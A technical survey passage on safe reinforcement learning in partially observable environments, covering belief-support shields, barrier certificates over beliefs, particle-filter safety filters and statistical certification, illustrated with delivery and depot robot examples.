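Extra observations give the learner less information than the hidden states would. *Sample-Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Multiple Observations In Hindsight* (2023) lets the learner draw several observations from each hidden state after the episode. In the paper's version of the lock, both states produce the same random observations until the last step, so the learner can't identify the wrong action from them, however many it draws.

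*Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* (2024) uses hindsight states to train a map from complex observations, such as images, to a small set of underlying states. An algorithm for ordinary MDPs can then run on the map's output. This setting is easier than a general POMDP because each observation determines the underlying state, so the learner only has to learn the map. If the map makes mistakes, the problem becomes partially observable again for the algorithm.

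Hindsight states reduce the number of episodes needed for learning, but they do not make planning easier, because planning is hard even with a perfect model. They also do not raise the best result that a policy limited to observations can achieve. The bound for HOP-B concerns reward, so it does not establish that a policy meets a cost limit during or after training.

If the designers know which states are unsafe, the learner can also use the recorded states to compute the cost of each step after the episode, so it no longer needs a judge to supply that cost. This works only if the recording includes whatever makes a state unsafe.

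It is riskier to copy a policy that sees the state. An expert that sees the floor never needs to stop for a second reading, so its recorded behaviour contains no examples of this. A robot that imitates the expert doesn't learn that it should sometimes stop and look again.

### Latent states learned from pixels

Even a short window of camera images can take far too many forms to list. Hogewind and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with Safe SLAC, which learns a compact summary of the history, called a latent state. A neural network updates the summary after each action and image. They trained the network to predict the next image, the reward and whether the next step will violate the safety requirement. SLAC, the method they extended, predicted only images and rewards.

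Two more networks, called critics, estimate future reward and future cost from the latent state. Training then maximises reward minus λ times cost, with λ adjusted as in the window method. The original SLAC gave its policy a truncated history, but Hogewind and colleagues got better results by giving the policy the latent state instead.

Unlike a fixed window, a latent state could retain the information from the depot sign down a corridor of any length, but this is not guaranteed. During training, the network infers latent states from truncated stretches of recorded history, so training may do little to teach it to retain information for longer than one stretch. If the information is lost, the estimated cost of each bay becomes an average over both possibilities, as it does in the window model. Safe SLAC has no equivalent to the bound on the resulting error that the window model provides when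 κ is known.

Hogewind and colleagues report that Safe SLAC is competitive with more complex methods on standard simulated tasks. One of these, LAMBDA, samples several plausible models of the environment and trains against the one that predicts the highest cost. Its policies stay below the cost limit, possibly at the expense of reward, whereas Safe SLAC is designed to use the full limit. Without a bound on the cost critic's error, an operator cannot calculate how much margin to leave below the limit and has to measure the finished policy's cost in new episodes.

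## Shields computed from the set of possible states

A robot that tracks its belief support, the set of states it could be in, keeps the information from the depot sign however long the corridor is, because once the sign has ruled out "right bay flooded", nothing in the corridor makes it possible again. A shield uses the support to filter the robot's actions. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) showed how to compute such a shield, and Carr and colleagues used it to train agents with deep reinforcement learning.

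### From a support to a list of allowed actions

The agent must reach a goal state with probability one and have zero probability of reaching an unsafe state. A policy is "winning" if it meets both requirements, and a belief support is winning if some policy can meet them from that support. A winning region is a set of winning supports.

The shield works in three steps:

1. Before training, a program computes a winning region from a model of the environment.
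2. During an episode, the shield updates the belief support after every action and observation.
3. Before each action, the shield works out which supports could follow, one for each possible observation. It allows the action only if all of them lie in the winning region.

After action a and observation z, the new support is

B′ = {s′ : O(z | s′) > 0, and P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B}

This is the belief update with the sizes of the probabilities removed.

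If the agent only has to avoid unsafe states, the program can start with every support that contains no unsafe state. It deletes each support from which every action might lead outside the remaining set, and repeats this until nothing changes. If the agent must also reach a goal, the program also deletes supports from which no path inside the set leads to the goal.

Suppose the depot robot can read the sign before it sets off, but cannot stop or turn round in the corridor. If it reads "left bay flooded", the shield later blocks the left turn. If it sets off without reading, either bay might be flooded, so either turn could lead into water. The program therefore deletes the support (the set of possible states) that the robot would have at the end of the corridor, then the one a step earlier, and so on back to the depot. The shield then blocks "set off" until the robot has read the sign.

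A robot that knew which bay was flooded could win in either case. Each state is winning on its own, but the support containing both is not, so the winning region has to be made up of supports rather than single states.

The number of supports can be enormous. Obstacle, one of the test environments, has only 37 states, but these states form about 137 billion non-empty subsets. Deciding whether a winning policy exists is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the computation time grows exponentially with the size of the model.

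Junges, Jansen and Seshia therefore build the region up from simple policies, which they find with a solver for logical constraints. One example is a small maze with three cells that look alike. The agent must go south from the middle cell to reach the goal, but north from the outer two to avoid traps. A policy that depends only on the current observation cannot do both. The solver first finds a winning policy for cells further north, and the method then treats "follow that policy from here" as a single extra action. With this action available, the solver finds a winning policy for the outer cells too.

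If the resulting region is smaller than the largest possible one, the shield is still safe but blocks some actions unnecessarily. In the six environments that Carr and colleagues tested, which had between 37 and 5,976 states, computing the shield took from 2 seconds to just under 3 minutes.

### What the guarantee needs from the model and the policy

The sizes of the probabilities do not matter for reaching the goal, just as they do not matter for avoiding unsafe states, as the first section explained. If a path to the goal remains from every support in the region, and the policy might follow it, each attempt succeeds with at least some fixed probability c > 0. The chance of n failures in a row is at most (1 − c)ⁿ, which tends to zero however small c is.

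The two parts of the requirement need different things:

| Requirement | Transitions in the model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid unsafe states | At least every transition that can really happen | Any policy that takes only allowed actions |
| Avoid unsafe states and reach the goal | Exactly those that can really happen | Must also be fair |

For avoidance, extra transitions in the model only make the shield more cautious, but a missing one can make it fail. If the model omits that the robot sometimes skids one cell too far, the shield may let the robot drive up to a staircase. The formal definition and theorem by Carr and colleagues correctly allow extra transitions but not missing ones. The sentence introducing the theorem states the reverse, which would permit this kind of omission.

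When the agent must also reach a goal, an extra transition in the model can do harm too. Suppose a door sometimes opens in the model but is always locked in reality. The shield may then let the robot into a room with no other exit. Both theorems also assume that the model correctly lists the observations each state can produce.

A shield blocks actions but does not choose among the remaining ones, so an agent could stay in the winning region forever without reaching the goal. A fair policy prevents this by taking every allowed action infinitely often in any situation that recurs infinitely often. A policy is fair if it gives each allowed action a positive probability, as most policies do while they explore. A trained policy that always picks its highest-ranked action may not be fair. It would still avoid unsafe states but could lose the guarantee of reaching the goal.

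Even a fair policy doesn't guarantee that the agent reaches the goal within a fixed time. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the agent reaches the goal with probability one but needs a million attempts on average. Carr and colleagues note that shields for a fixed number of steps do guarantee a time limit.

### Training behind a shield

The six test environments are grids with rare rewards. In Obstacle, the agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move takes it. In Refuel, a rover with noisy position and battery readings must not run out of energy. The other four involve collecting rocks, passing patrols, escaping from a faster robot and catching a robot before it leaves. Carr and colleagues trained agents with five learning algorithms, with and without a shield. They also tested a state estimator, which gives the agent the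 belief support as an extra input but doesn't block any actions.

The table shows results averaged over the six environments for REINFORCE, a basic policy-learning algorithm. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, each with at most one violation.

| Setting | Violations during training | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed at once after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
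| Shield phased out after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

The state estimator sped up learning but did not prevent violations, because it describes where the agent might be, not where an action might lead. In Obstacle, a shielded agent with the estimator learned quickly, while one without it needed about 2,000 episodes to learn how observations relate to positions and values. Information alone could not replace the shield, since an unshielded agent that received its observation, the support and the list of actions the shield would allow still earned less than a shielded agent that received only its observation.

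Shields help partly by keeping agents alive long enough to find rewards. In Obstacle, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but reached the goal after about 47 steps with one. In the patrol environment, an unshielded agent with neither aid learned to hide in a corner and received an average reward of −100, when the best possible was 991.

To phase the shield out, the researchers gradually lowered the probability of applying it from one to zero. This let the agent try some forbidden actions and learn from the penalties. The shield still blocked some actions during this period, which partly explains the low violation count during training. The difference afterwards, 5 violations against 502, suggests that the agent had also learned to avoid danger itself. The five violations show that the guarantee ends with the shield, although the paper's abstract describes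 such agents as remaining safe. Carr and colleagues suggest phasing out the shield when entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not critical.

A shield can also lower performance. In Refuel, an unshielded rover often reached the goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery. The shielded rover turned back to recharge and needed several attempts, so it never arrived if episodes were too short. In the escape environment, the shield mostly blocked actions with a very small chance of collision and barely affected the reward.

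A planner benefits more from a shield that also filters its simulations of the future. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) adds shields to POMCP, which chooses each action by simulating many possible futures. In a version of Refuel with 470 states, the unshielded planner earned an average return of 742 but visited unsafe states 40 times per run. Filtering only the next action prevented all unsafe visits, but the return fell to −262 because the planner still evaluated actions using simulated futures that the shield would later block. When the shield also filtered the simulations, the return rose to 905, again without unsafe visits.

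POMCP represents the belief by a sample of states. The sample can miss a possible state, which weakens the shield's guarantee. With 10,000 independent samples, a state with probability 1 in 10,000 is absent about 37% of the time, and the shield would then treat it as impossible. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk for the version that filters only the next action, and say that a large enough sample can make that version safe. Updating the support exactly from the model's graph removes the problem.

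### The delivery robot never goes fast

The delivery robot's sensor never rules out a wet floor, so the shield always stops the robot from going fast. As a result, the robot never falls, but it also never makes a fast delivery.

A better algorithm could not make this shield less strict, because the strictness comes from the requirement and the sensor. The shield would be just as strict if the sensor missed only one wet floor in a billion.

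A different sensor would help if it never missed a wet floor. Suppose a new one detects every wet floor but also reads "wet" on 10% of dry floors. After a "dry" reading, the support is {dry}, and the shield allows the robot to go fast. This happens in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of episodes, with no falls, and false alarms only slow the robot down.

An agent may also be able to seek such information itself. In the escape environment, it can scan the whole grid instead of moving. In one run, the shield blocked two of the possible moves, and the agent scanned, which reduced the number of positions where its pursuer might be.

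Deleting unlikely events from the model is riskier. If the designers leave out the original sensor's misses as negligible, the computed support after "dry" becomes {dry}. The robot then goes fast in 83% of episodes and falls in 1%. The shield's calculation rules out these falls, but it is correct only for a model in which the sensor never misses, and the robot's real sensor does.

The designers could instead explicitly accept some risk. Sheng and colleagues describe an earlier method whose rules use probabilities, such as moving fast only if the chance of clutter ahead is below 7%. Certificates of this kind, covered in the next section, require the probabilities that a support-based shield can ignore. The general problem also becomes undecidable, as *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015) notes for reaching a goal with at least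 a given probability.

### Splitting a large shield into smaller ones

Large environments often have parts that interact only at their edges. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide the model into submodels, such as the four quarters of a grid. Each submodel includes the states just beyond its border but treats them as end points. A program computes a local shield for each submodel and can compute them in parallel. During an episode, each local shield receives the part of the belief support that lies in its area, and the agent may take only actions that every local shield allows.

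The table compares total computing times. The limit was 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

| Environment | States | One shield | Local shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Obstacle, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | Timed out | 1,605 s |
| Refuel, 16 × 16 | 4,609 | Timed out | 860 s |
| Evade (escape), 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
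| Intercept (catch), 16 × 16 | 49,235 | Timed out | 4,601 s |

The paper reports a hundredfold increase in the size of environment that shielding can handle, but its timings show a smaller gain. The largest environment for which a single shield was feasible had 10,368 states. Among environments with a stated size, the largest that needed local shields had 49,235, about five times as many. In 2023, Sheng and colleagues had already split environments by location and computed regions for one with 1.2 million states, where computing a single region for the whole environment exceeded their one-hour limit.

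Agents with local shields had no violations. During training, they reached the goal in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield and 25% for agents with no shield. After training, both kinds of shielded agents reached the goal in 95% of runs, compared with 40% for unshielded agents.

Splitting a shield by region can make it more cautious. In an example from Sheng and colleagues, a robot moves one cell 80% of the time and two cells otherwise. It starts in a cell just inside a room, where going east or south might hit an obstacle. It can go back to the previous room and re-enter until it overshoots to a safer cell, which eventually happens with probability one. A single shield allows this. With one region per room, the starting cell and the previous room each count as winning only if the other already does. The computation therefore never marks either as winning, and the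 split shield treats the starting cell as losing.

Combining local shields can also leave no allowed action. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu prove that every action allowed by all the local shields avoids unsafe states, but not that such an action always exists. Suppose we divide the depot model by which bay is flooded. The flooded bay is known within each submodel, so both local shields let the robot set off without reading the sign. At the end of the corridor, one shield allows only a right turn and the other only a left turn. The robot then has no allowed action and, by assumption, cannot stop. Sheng and colleagues avoid this by requiring the whole support to lie in the winning region of a single submodel, but this blocks more actions.

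In both papers the researchers chose the divisions by hand. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu propose finding the divisions automatically by looking for parts of the transition graph with few connections to each other.

### Several agents that see different things

A support-based shield assumes a single observer. When several agents cannot communicate, each may consider a different set of states possible, and an action may be safe only in combination with what the others do. *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments* (Melcer, 2025) gives an example with four states. Agent 1 knows that the state is A or C. If it is A, agent 2 considers A and B possible, and if it is C, agent 2 considers C and D possible. Agent 1 has ruled out B and D but must still work out what it would do there, because agent 2 has to allow for those cases. Agent 2 faces the same problem, and the reasoning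 can continue indefinitely.

*Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) avoids this reasoning by planning all the shields together in advance. The method first computes which joint actions are safe in each state, as if a central controller could see everything. It then gives each agent a list of allowed actions for each of its observations. Every combination of choices from these lists must be safe in every state where the agents could have those observations, and no list may be empty.

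Suppose two agents each choose between actions a and b. They must choose the same action in one state and different actions in another, and only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If the shield fixes agent 1's action at a, agent 2 would need to choose a in one state and b in the other, which it cannot do. If the shield fixes agent 2's action at a, agent 1 can adapt to the state, so both states are safe. Trying every assignment would take exponential time, so the method gives the constraints to a SAT solver, a program that searches for an assignment satisfying a logical formula.

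The underlying problem is undecidable when agents have different observations. The algorithm always finishes, but it sometimes reports failure even when a shield exists. It normally uses only the current observation, but adding earlier ones can make a solution easier to find.

In one environment, two agents could see each other only when they were within two cells of each other. Unshielded agents had 113 violations per 100 episodes, while shielded agents had none and earned higher returns. The table shows average returns in a harder environment, a 6 × 6 grid where agents see only adjacent cells unless they switch on a flashlight, which then has to recharge.

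| Recharge time | Current observation only | One earlier step added | Central shield | No shield | Violations per 100 episodes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 5.1 |
| 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 81.6 | 83.5 | 5.2 |
| 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 | 5.5 |

The longer the flashlight takes to recharge, the more performance is lost by using separate shields. Letting each agent remember one earlier step recovers much of this loss, because an agent that has just seen the other knows that the other cannot yet be close enough to collide. The central shield needs the true state, which agents without communication do not have at deployment.

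### Learning a shield from catastrophes

All of these shields need a model before training begins. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) starts without one. Its agent stores every catastrophic combination of state and action in a table and never takes that action in that state again, but it has no protection the first time it encounters each danger.

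The method, ShieldPPO, assumes that the environment is discrete, that the table fits in memory and that the agent immediately learns which action was the mistake. If there are K catastrophic combinations, one agent can cause at most K catastrophes. Ten agents with separate tables could cause up to 10K in total, but if they share one table and update it immediately, the limit stays close to K.

The researchers tested the method on a grid where tiles are sometimes covered with lava. Only ShieldPPO converged to the best policy in the single-agent test. The other algorithms all repeated a mistake within 200 episodes. Two cautious versions of another method had fewer accidents overall, but only because they almost never moved. When ten agents shared a table, they converged about ten times faster than agents with separate tables.

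The experiment provides little evidence about hidden states because the agents, although they could not see the lava, received a code for the current arrangement of lava tiles, with only the rarest arrangements grouped under one code. The delivery robot has no such code. If its table lists the true condition of the floor, the robot cannot tell which entry applies. If the table lists sensor readings, a robot that always goes fast will first fall after a "wet" reading within about 25 episodes on average, and after a "dry" reading within about 100. After these two falls, the table forbids going fast altogether, as the computed shield does.

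Identifying the mistake can be just as hard. When the depot robot drives into a flooded bay, the last action was the turn, but the mistake was setting off without reading the sign. Shperberg and colleagues suggest tracing the cause by running a simulator backwards or asking experts to investigate, as they do after aviation accidents. They leave to future work the case where the agent learns only that an episode contained a mistake, not when it happened.

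## Barrier certificates over beliefs

A shield based on belief supports never lets the delivery robot go fast, because the sensor cannot rule out a wet floor. An operator who accepts a small risk of falling needs a certificate that bounds that risk. Barrier certificates do this with a function B that assigns a danger level to each state. Their original form assumes that the state is visible.

### The bound when the state is visible

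In the simplest version, B meets three conditions under a fixed policy:

- B is at least 0 in every state.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From every safe state, the expected value of B after one step is no higher than its current value (the no-rise condition).

A quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value is a supermartingale. To derive the bound, start a run in state s₀ and freeze B at the moment the run first enters an unsafe state. The frozen value still cannot rise on average, so its average over all runs is at most B(s₀) after any number of steps n. Runs that have become unsafe contribute at least 1 to this average, and the others contribute at least 0. Therefore

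Pr(unsafe within n steps) ≤ E[frozen value after n steps] ≤ B(s₀)

The right-hand side does not depend on n, so a function that starts at 0.01 limits the chance of ever becoming unsafe to 1%. Only the ratio of B's starting level to its minimum level in unsafe states matters. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) lets B start at a level α and requires it to be at least β in unsafe states, which gives a bound of α/β.

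Many systems cannot meet the no-rise condition with a useful starting value. If random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, the system will eventually become unsafe, as Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, point out. They therefore cover a fixed number of steps H and let B rise by up to c per step on average. Each step adds at most c to the average of the frozen value, so

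Pr(unsafe within H steps) ≤ B(s₀) + c · H

If the barrier starts at 0.01 and c = 0.0001, the bound after 500 steps is 0.01 + 500 × 0.0001 = 0.06. After 9,900 steps, the bound reaches 1 and is useless.

The bound also depends on how good a function the designer can find. On a model of a moving vehicle, Mathiesen and colleagues certified an 87% chance of staying safe with a neural network as B. The standard search over polynomials either certified 0% or ran out of computing resources on the same model.

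### The condition that needs the state

Hiding the state does not affect the first two conditions, because they concern only B and the list of unsafe states. The no-rise condition also depends on what the agent does in each state. Neustroev and colleagues define a policy as a function of time and the state, so the model determines the expected next value of B.

An agent that cannot see the state may act differently in the same state. On a wet floor, the delivery robot goes fast if its sensor reads "dry" and slowly if it reads "wet". The chance of a fall is 50% at the fast speed and zero at the slow one, so the state alone does not determine how much the danger rises.

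Before deployment, a designer with a model and a finished policy can treat the state and the agent's memory as one larger state. The policy is a function of this larger state, so the designer can again check the no-rise condition. This does not help a filter that has to approve or change actions during a run, because the filter would still need the hidden part of the state to evaluate B.

### Replacing the state with the belief

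If the model is known, the agent can treat its belief as an observable state, because the current belief and the next action determine the probabilities of the next belief.

Let the hidden state again include a memory bit for past violations. Let V be a function of the belief that is always at least the probability that this bit is on. If V does not rise on average, then

Pr(violation within H steps) = E[b_H(violated)] ≤ E[V(b_H)] ≤ V(b₀)

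where b₀ is the starting belief and b_H the belief after H steps. The equality holds only if the belief is correct. If the agent computes it from a wrong model, b_H(violated) is just a number in its memory, and its average need not match the true violation rate.

For a robot that goes fast only after a "dry" reading, V can be the probability of a fall given its readings so far. V starts at 1%. A "dry" reading, which has probability 0.83, raises it to 1.2%, and a "wet" reading lowers it to zero. The average over the two readings is still 1%, so the certificate gives the exact risk.

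### Certificates that cover every observation

Ahmadi, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Uncertain POMDPs Using Barrier Certificates*, and Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, use a stricter condition without averages. They choose a time τ and a limit λ, and call a belief unsafe if it gives the unsafe states a total probability above λ. Their function B depends on the time and the belief:

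- B(0, b₀) < 0 for every allowed starting belief b₀.
- B(τ, b) > 0 for every unsafe belief b.
- B(t, b′) ≤ B(t − 1, b) for every step t up to τ, every belief b, every action and every observation, where b′ is the updated belief.

The value of B starts below zero and never rises, so the belief cannot be unsafe at time τ. To cover the whole episode, B would have to be positive on unsafe beliefs at every step, not only at τ.

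Requiring this for every observation makes the certificate much stricter when accidents are visible. If the robot notices when it falls, each fall raises its belief in "fallen" to 100%. Any policy that might fall then breaks every limit below 100%, so the certificate is as strict as a shield. The averaged version avoids this by weighting each observation by its probability.

The researchers search for B among polynomials. The belief update is a ratio of two linear functions of the old belief, so multiplying by the denominator turns each condition into a polynomial inequality. A solver then looks for coefficients that make the relevant polynomial a sum of squares, which is never negative. A failed search does not show that the system is unsafe, because some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares and the designer has to fix the degree in advance.

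The 2018 paper tests the method on a simulated Mars rover that uses a noisy sensor to tell good rocks from bad ones. The designers know only an interval for the sensor's accuracy, so the condition on B must hold for every value in that interval. The table compares the certified lower bounds on the belief in the correct rock types with the worst-case values from separate model-checking software.

| Belief | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Worst case |
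|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rocks, step 10 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Both rocks, step 20 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Rock 1, step 10, second policy | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Rock 2, step 20, second policy | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Higher degrees brought the bounds closer to the worst case without exceeding it.

The 2019 paper applies related functions to advertising, where a website infers a viewer's interest from the number of likes. A function of degree 3 showed that the site could never become certain of high interest, but one of degree 1 was too coarse to show this. In a second example, a program teaches a learner one of 16 hypotheses. To bring the learner's belief in the target to 0.8, the certificates required 11 examples from a greedy teacher and 6 from one that aimed at intermediate hypotheses. The second teacher also did better in simulations.

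The teaching example uses a theorem for fixed policies, and the theorem as printed has a gap. It divides the beliefs into regions according to the policy's action and gives each region its own function. Each function must not rise on steps that start in its region, but no condition relates the functions to each other when the belief crosses into another region.

Suppose an action in region 1 raises the belief in danger from 20% to 80%, which lies in region 2, and later actions leave it unchanged. If the limit is 70%, the final belief is unsafe. Yet using the constant −1 for region 1 and "belief minus 0.6" for region 2 meets every printed condition. An added condition would rule this out by requiring the new region's function just after a crossing to be no higher than the old region's function just before it. The basic theorem, which uses one function for all beliefs, does not have this problem.

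### What "safe" means under a risk limit

Under a shield, a robot is safe if it is not in an unsafe state, while under a limit on the belief, it is safe if it is unlikely to be in one, given what it has seen. Suppose the operator allows an action only if the risk of a fall, given the sensor reading, is at most 2%. Going fast has a risk of about 1.2% after a "dry" reading and 23.5% after a "wet" one, so the robot may go fast only after a "dry" reading.

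| Rule | Episodes in which the robot goes fast | Episodes with a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | 0% | 0% |
| Risk of at most 2% after each reading | 83% | 1% |
| Violation rate of at most 2% over all episodes | 87% | 2% |

The last rule lets the robot go fast after a quarter of its "wet" readings, because the low risk after "dry" readings offsets the added risk. A limit applied to each belief separately does not allow this offsetting.

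A fall after a "dry" reading does not breach the 2% limit, since the action was within the limit when the robot took it. One fall therefore cannot show that the certificate was wrong. A judge would need many episodes to show that, as the next section explains.

Limits on belief can also allow a robot with less information to fall more often. With a 5% limit, a robot without a sensor could always go fast, because it would fall in exactly 5% of episodes. A robot with a sensor would have to slow down after "wet", and would fall in 1%. Designers who want the robot to use its sensor have to require this separately.

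### A filter that checks thousands of possible states

Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, apply barrier functions to robots that must reach a goal and avoid an unsafe region without knowing exactly where they are. The belief consists of thousands of particles, each a guess at the true state. A motion model moves the particles, and each measurement favours those that explain it best. Three controllers share the work:

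1. The reference controller steers the average particle towards the goal.
2. The information-gathering controller adjusts this command as little as possible while reducing the expected uncertainty.
3. The safety filter adjusts the result as little as possible to keep nearly all particles out of the unsafe region.

Only the information-gathering controller is learned. It relies on a Lyapunov function, which stays positive while the robot is too uncertain. Some action must always be expected to reduce it. The researchers obtain this function by training a reinforcement learning agent that is penalized for every step and for greater uncertainty, then reversing the sign of its value function. They prove that the exact optimal value function works if its values stay within a stated bound, but a trained network only approximates that function. In a small test with two particles, the required decrease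 held for 98% of sampled beliefs, and every simulated run still located the robot.

The designers write the safety margin by hand, for example as the distance to an obstacle. Between measurements, the filter does the following:

1. It records the smallest margin each of the N particles has had since the last measurement.
2. It ranks the particles by this margin and keeps the best (N + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, where δ is the accepted risk.
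3. It finds the command closest to the proposed one that meets a barrier condition for every particle it has kept.

With 8,000 particles and δ = 1%, the filter keeps 7,921 and ignores 79. If the true state is a random draw from the same distribution as the particles, it ranks among those kept with probability at least 99%. This ranking argument is a form of conformal prediction. By the theorem, the robot stays safe until the next measurement with probability at least 1 − δ if a suitable command always exists.

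Over M measurements, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is (1 − δ)^M. For ten seconds at five measurements per second, δ = 1% guarantees only a 60.5% chance. Raising this to 95% requires a δ of about 0.1% and at least 975 particles. For the same 95% target, the paper's printed formula gives a δ of 5.8%, which would guarantee only a 5% chance, so the formula appears to contain an error.

The researchers ran 100 simulations in each of two environments. In Lightdark, the robot moves along a line and gets its best readings at the edge of the unsafe region. In Antenna, it moves in two dimensions and measures only its distance to an antenna. δ was 1% in both. Each cell gives the percentages of runs that reached the goal, that stayed safe, and that did both.

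| Method | Lightdark | Antenna |
|---|---|---|
| Reference controller only | 51 / 100 / 51 | 53 / 37 / 33 |
| Reference and safety filter | 51 / 100 / 51 | 5 / 98 / 5 |
| Reference and information gathering | 100 / 3 / 3 | 97 / 41 / 40 |
| All three controllers | 99 / 100 / 99 | 95 / 98 / 95 |
| Best planner using tree search | 66 / 79 / 56 | 0 / 100 / 0 |

In Antenna, the filter prevented most violations but usually left the robot stuck unless it also gathered information. These results are not directly comparable with the planners' results, because the planners limited an expected cost based on distance from the unsafe region, not the probability of entering it.

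In a third environment, Bumper, the robot learns its position only by bumping into walls. The researchers had to raise δ to 10% because otherwise the initial belief was too uncertain for the robot to move. This lowers the guaranteed probability of staying safe over 50 measurements to only 0.5%. In practice, with a strong emphasis on information gathering, the robot stayed safe in 97% of runs. A weaker emphasis shortened the average successful path from 7.2 to 4.2 metres, but the robot stayed safe in only 88% of runs.

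The controllers can also conflict. In one run, the robot stopped because the filter blocked its way to the goal. Switching to the most informative direction after a second without progress freed it, but the researchers do not prove that this always works.

They also tested the system on a floating platform that imitates a spacecraft robot. The platform located itself by detecting when it hit walls, though its velocity estimate came from an external motion-capture system with added noise. The filter ran 50 times per second with 8,000 particles. The paper describes individual successful runs but gives no failure rate for the hardware tests.

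### When the belief is wrong

All these guarantees fail if the belief underestimates the risk. Suppose the delivery robot keeps using its original model and computes a risk of 1.2% after every "dry" reading. The table shows the real risk when one part of the model is wrong.

| Actual conditions | Real risk after "dry" | Episodes with a fall |
|---|---|---|
| As in the model | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Sensor misses 40% of wet floors, not 20% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
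| Floor is wet 30% of the time, not 10% | 4.3% | 3.0% |
| Going fast on a wet floor causes a fall 90% of the time, not 50% | 2.2% | 1.8% |

Each error breaks the 2% limit after a "dry" reading, and nothing in the robot's calculation reveals it.

More readings can make the problem worse if their errors are not independent. Three "dry" readings in a row lower the computed risk to 0.06%, which is within a 0.1% limit. But if a dirty lens makes the sensor repeat the same error, the real risk stays at 1.2%, twelve times the limit.

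Interval models, as in the rover example, offer some protection. If the designers allow for any miss rate up to 33%, going fast after "dry" still meets the 2% limit. If they allow for 40%, going fast exceeds the limit, so the robot must always go slowly. The protection holds only if the interval contains the true miss rate, and it does not cover errors outside the model's form, such as repeated errors when the model assumes independent ones.

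Checking a fixed policy is more complicated when the agent's model is uncertain, because the agent chooses actions from the belief it computes, which may differ from the belief that the true probabilities would give. A complete check would have to follow both beliefs. A certificate that covers every action does not have this problem, because it holds however the agent chooses its action.

Vahs and colleagues assume that the particles are independent samples from the true belief, which is approximately right when there are many particles and the model is correct. They also assume that a measurement never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one. This second assumption could fail if a measurement gives more weight to the few particles that the filter had ignored, but they did not see this happen in their experiments.

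Their proof has another weakness, even if the model is correct. The filter chooses its command to keep the sampled particles safe, but the true state doesn't influence that choice. The particles can therefore look safer than the true state is, much as a model fits its training data better than new data. The difference is probably small with thousands of particles, but the theorem does not account for it.

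None of the three belief-space papers measures what happens when the model is deliberately made wrong by more than the stated uncertainty. The hardware runs by Vahs and colleagues show that their method can tolerate some mismatch between simulation and reality, but not how much.

### The cost of large beliefs

A belief over n states has n probabilities, and a general polynomial of degree 3 in n variables has (n + 3)(n + 2)(n + 1)/6 coefficients. With the 16 hypotheses in the teaching example, the polynomial has 969 coefficients. It would have 9,880 for the smallest environment in the shielding experiments, which has 37 states, and about 36 billion for the largest, which has 5,976. Letting the polynomial depend on time adds more.

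Ahmadi and colleagues propose splitting the search into one function per action. As they state the conditions, however, no function may rise under any action, so each is already a complete certificate and the split saves no work. They suggest reducing the computation by exploiting sparsity, meaning that many variables do not interact.

The particle filter approach applies the same hand-written margin to each particle, so it doesn't have to search for a function over all beliefs, and the number of conditions grows only in proportion to the number of particles. On the floating platform, it uses 8,000 particles, each with two position and two velocity values, for a total of 32,000 numbers. But a state with more variables generally needs many more particles to represent the belief well, and Vahs and colleagues leave such states to future work.

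## Statistical certificates from pass-or-fail traces

A certificate over beliefs fails if the model behind it is wrong. An operator without a trustworthy model can instead run the finished policy many times and count the violations. As long as the policy stays fixed, the episodes are independent, and the verdicts are correct, every episode has the same probability of a violation, and the count gives a bound on that probability. The bound does not depend on how the policy works or on whether the agent or the judge saw the state.

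### How many clean episodes are enough

If the violation rate is p, the probability of n episodes in a row without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a policy whose rate is above a limit ε, this is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. An operator who wants such a policy to pass with probability at most δ therefore needs (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, and taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε))

The table uses δ = 5%, or 95% confidence. For small limits, n is close to 3/ε.

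| Limit on the violation rate | Episodes needed, all without a violation | Chance that a robot that falls in 1% of episodes passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 55% |
| 2% | 149 | 22% |
| 1% | 299 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | Practically zero |
| One in a million | About 3 million | Practically zero |

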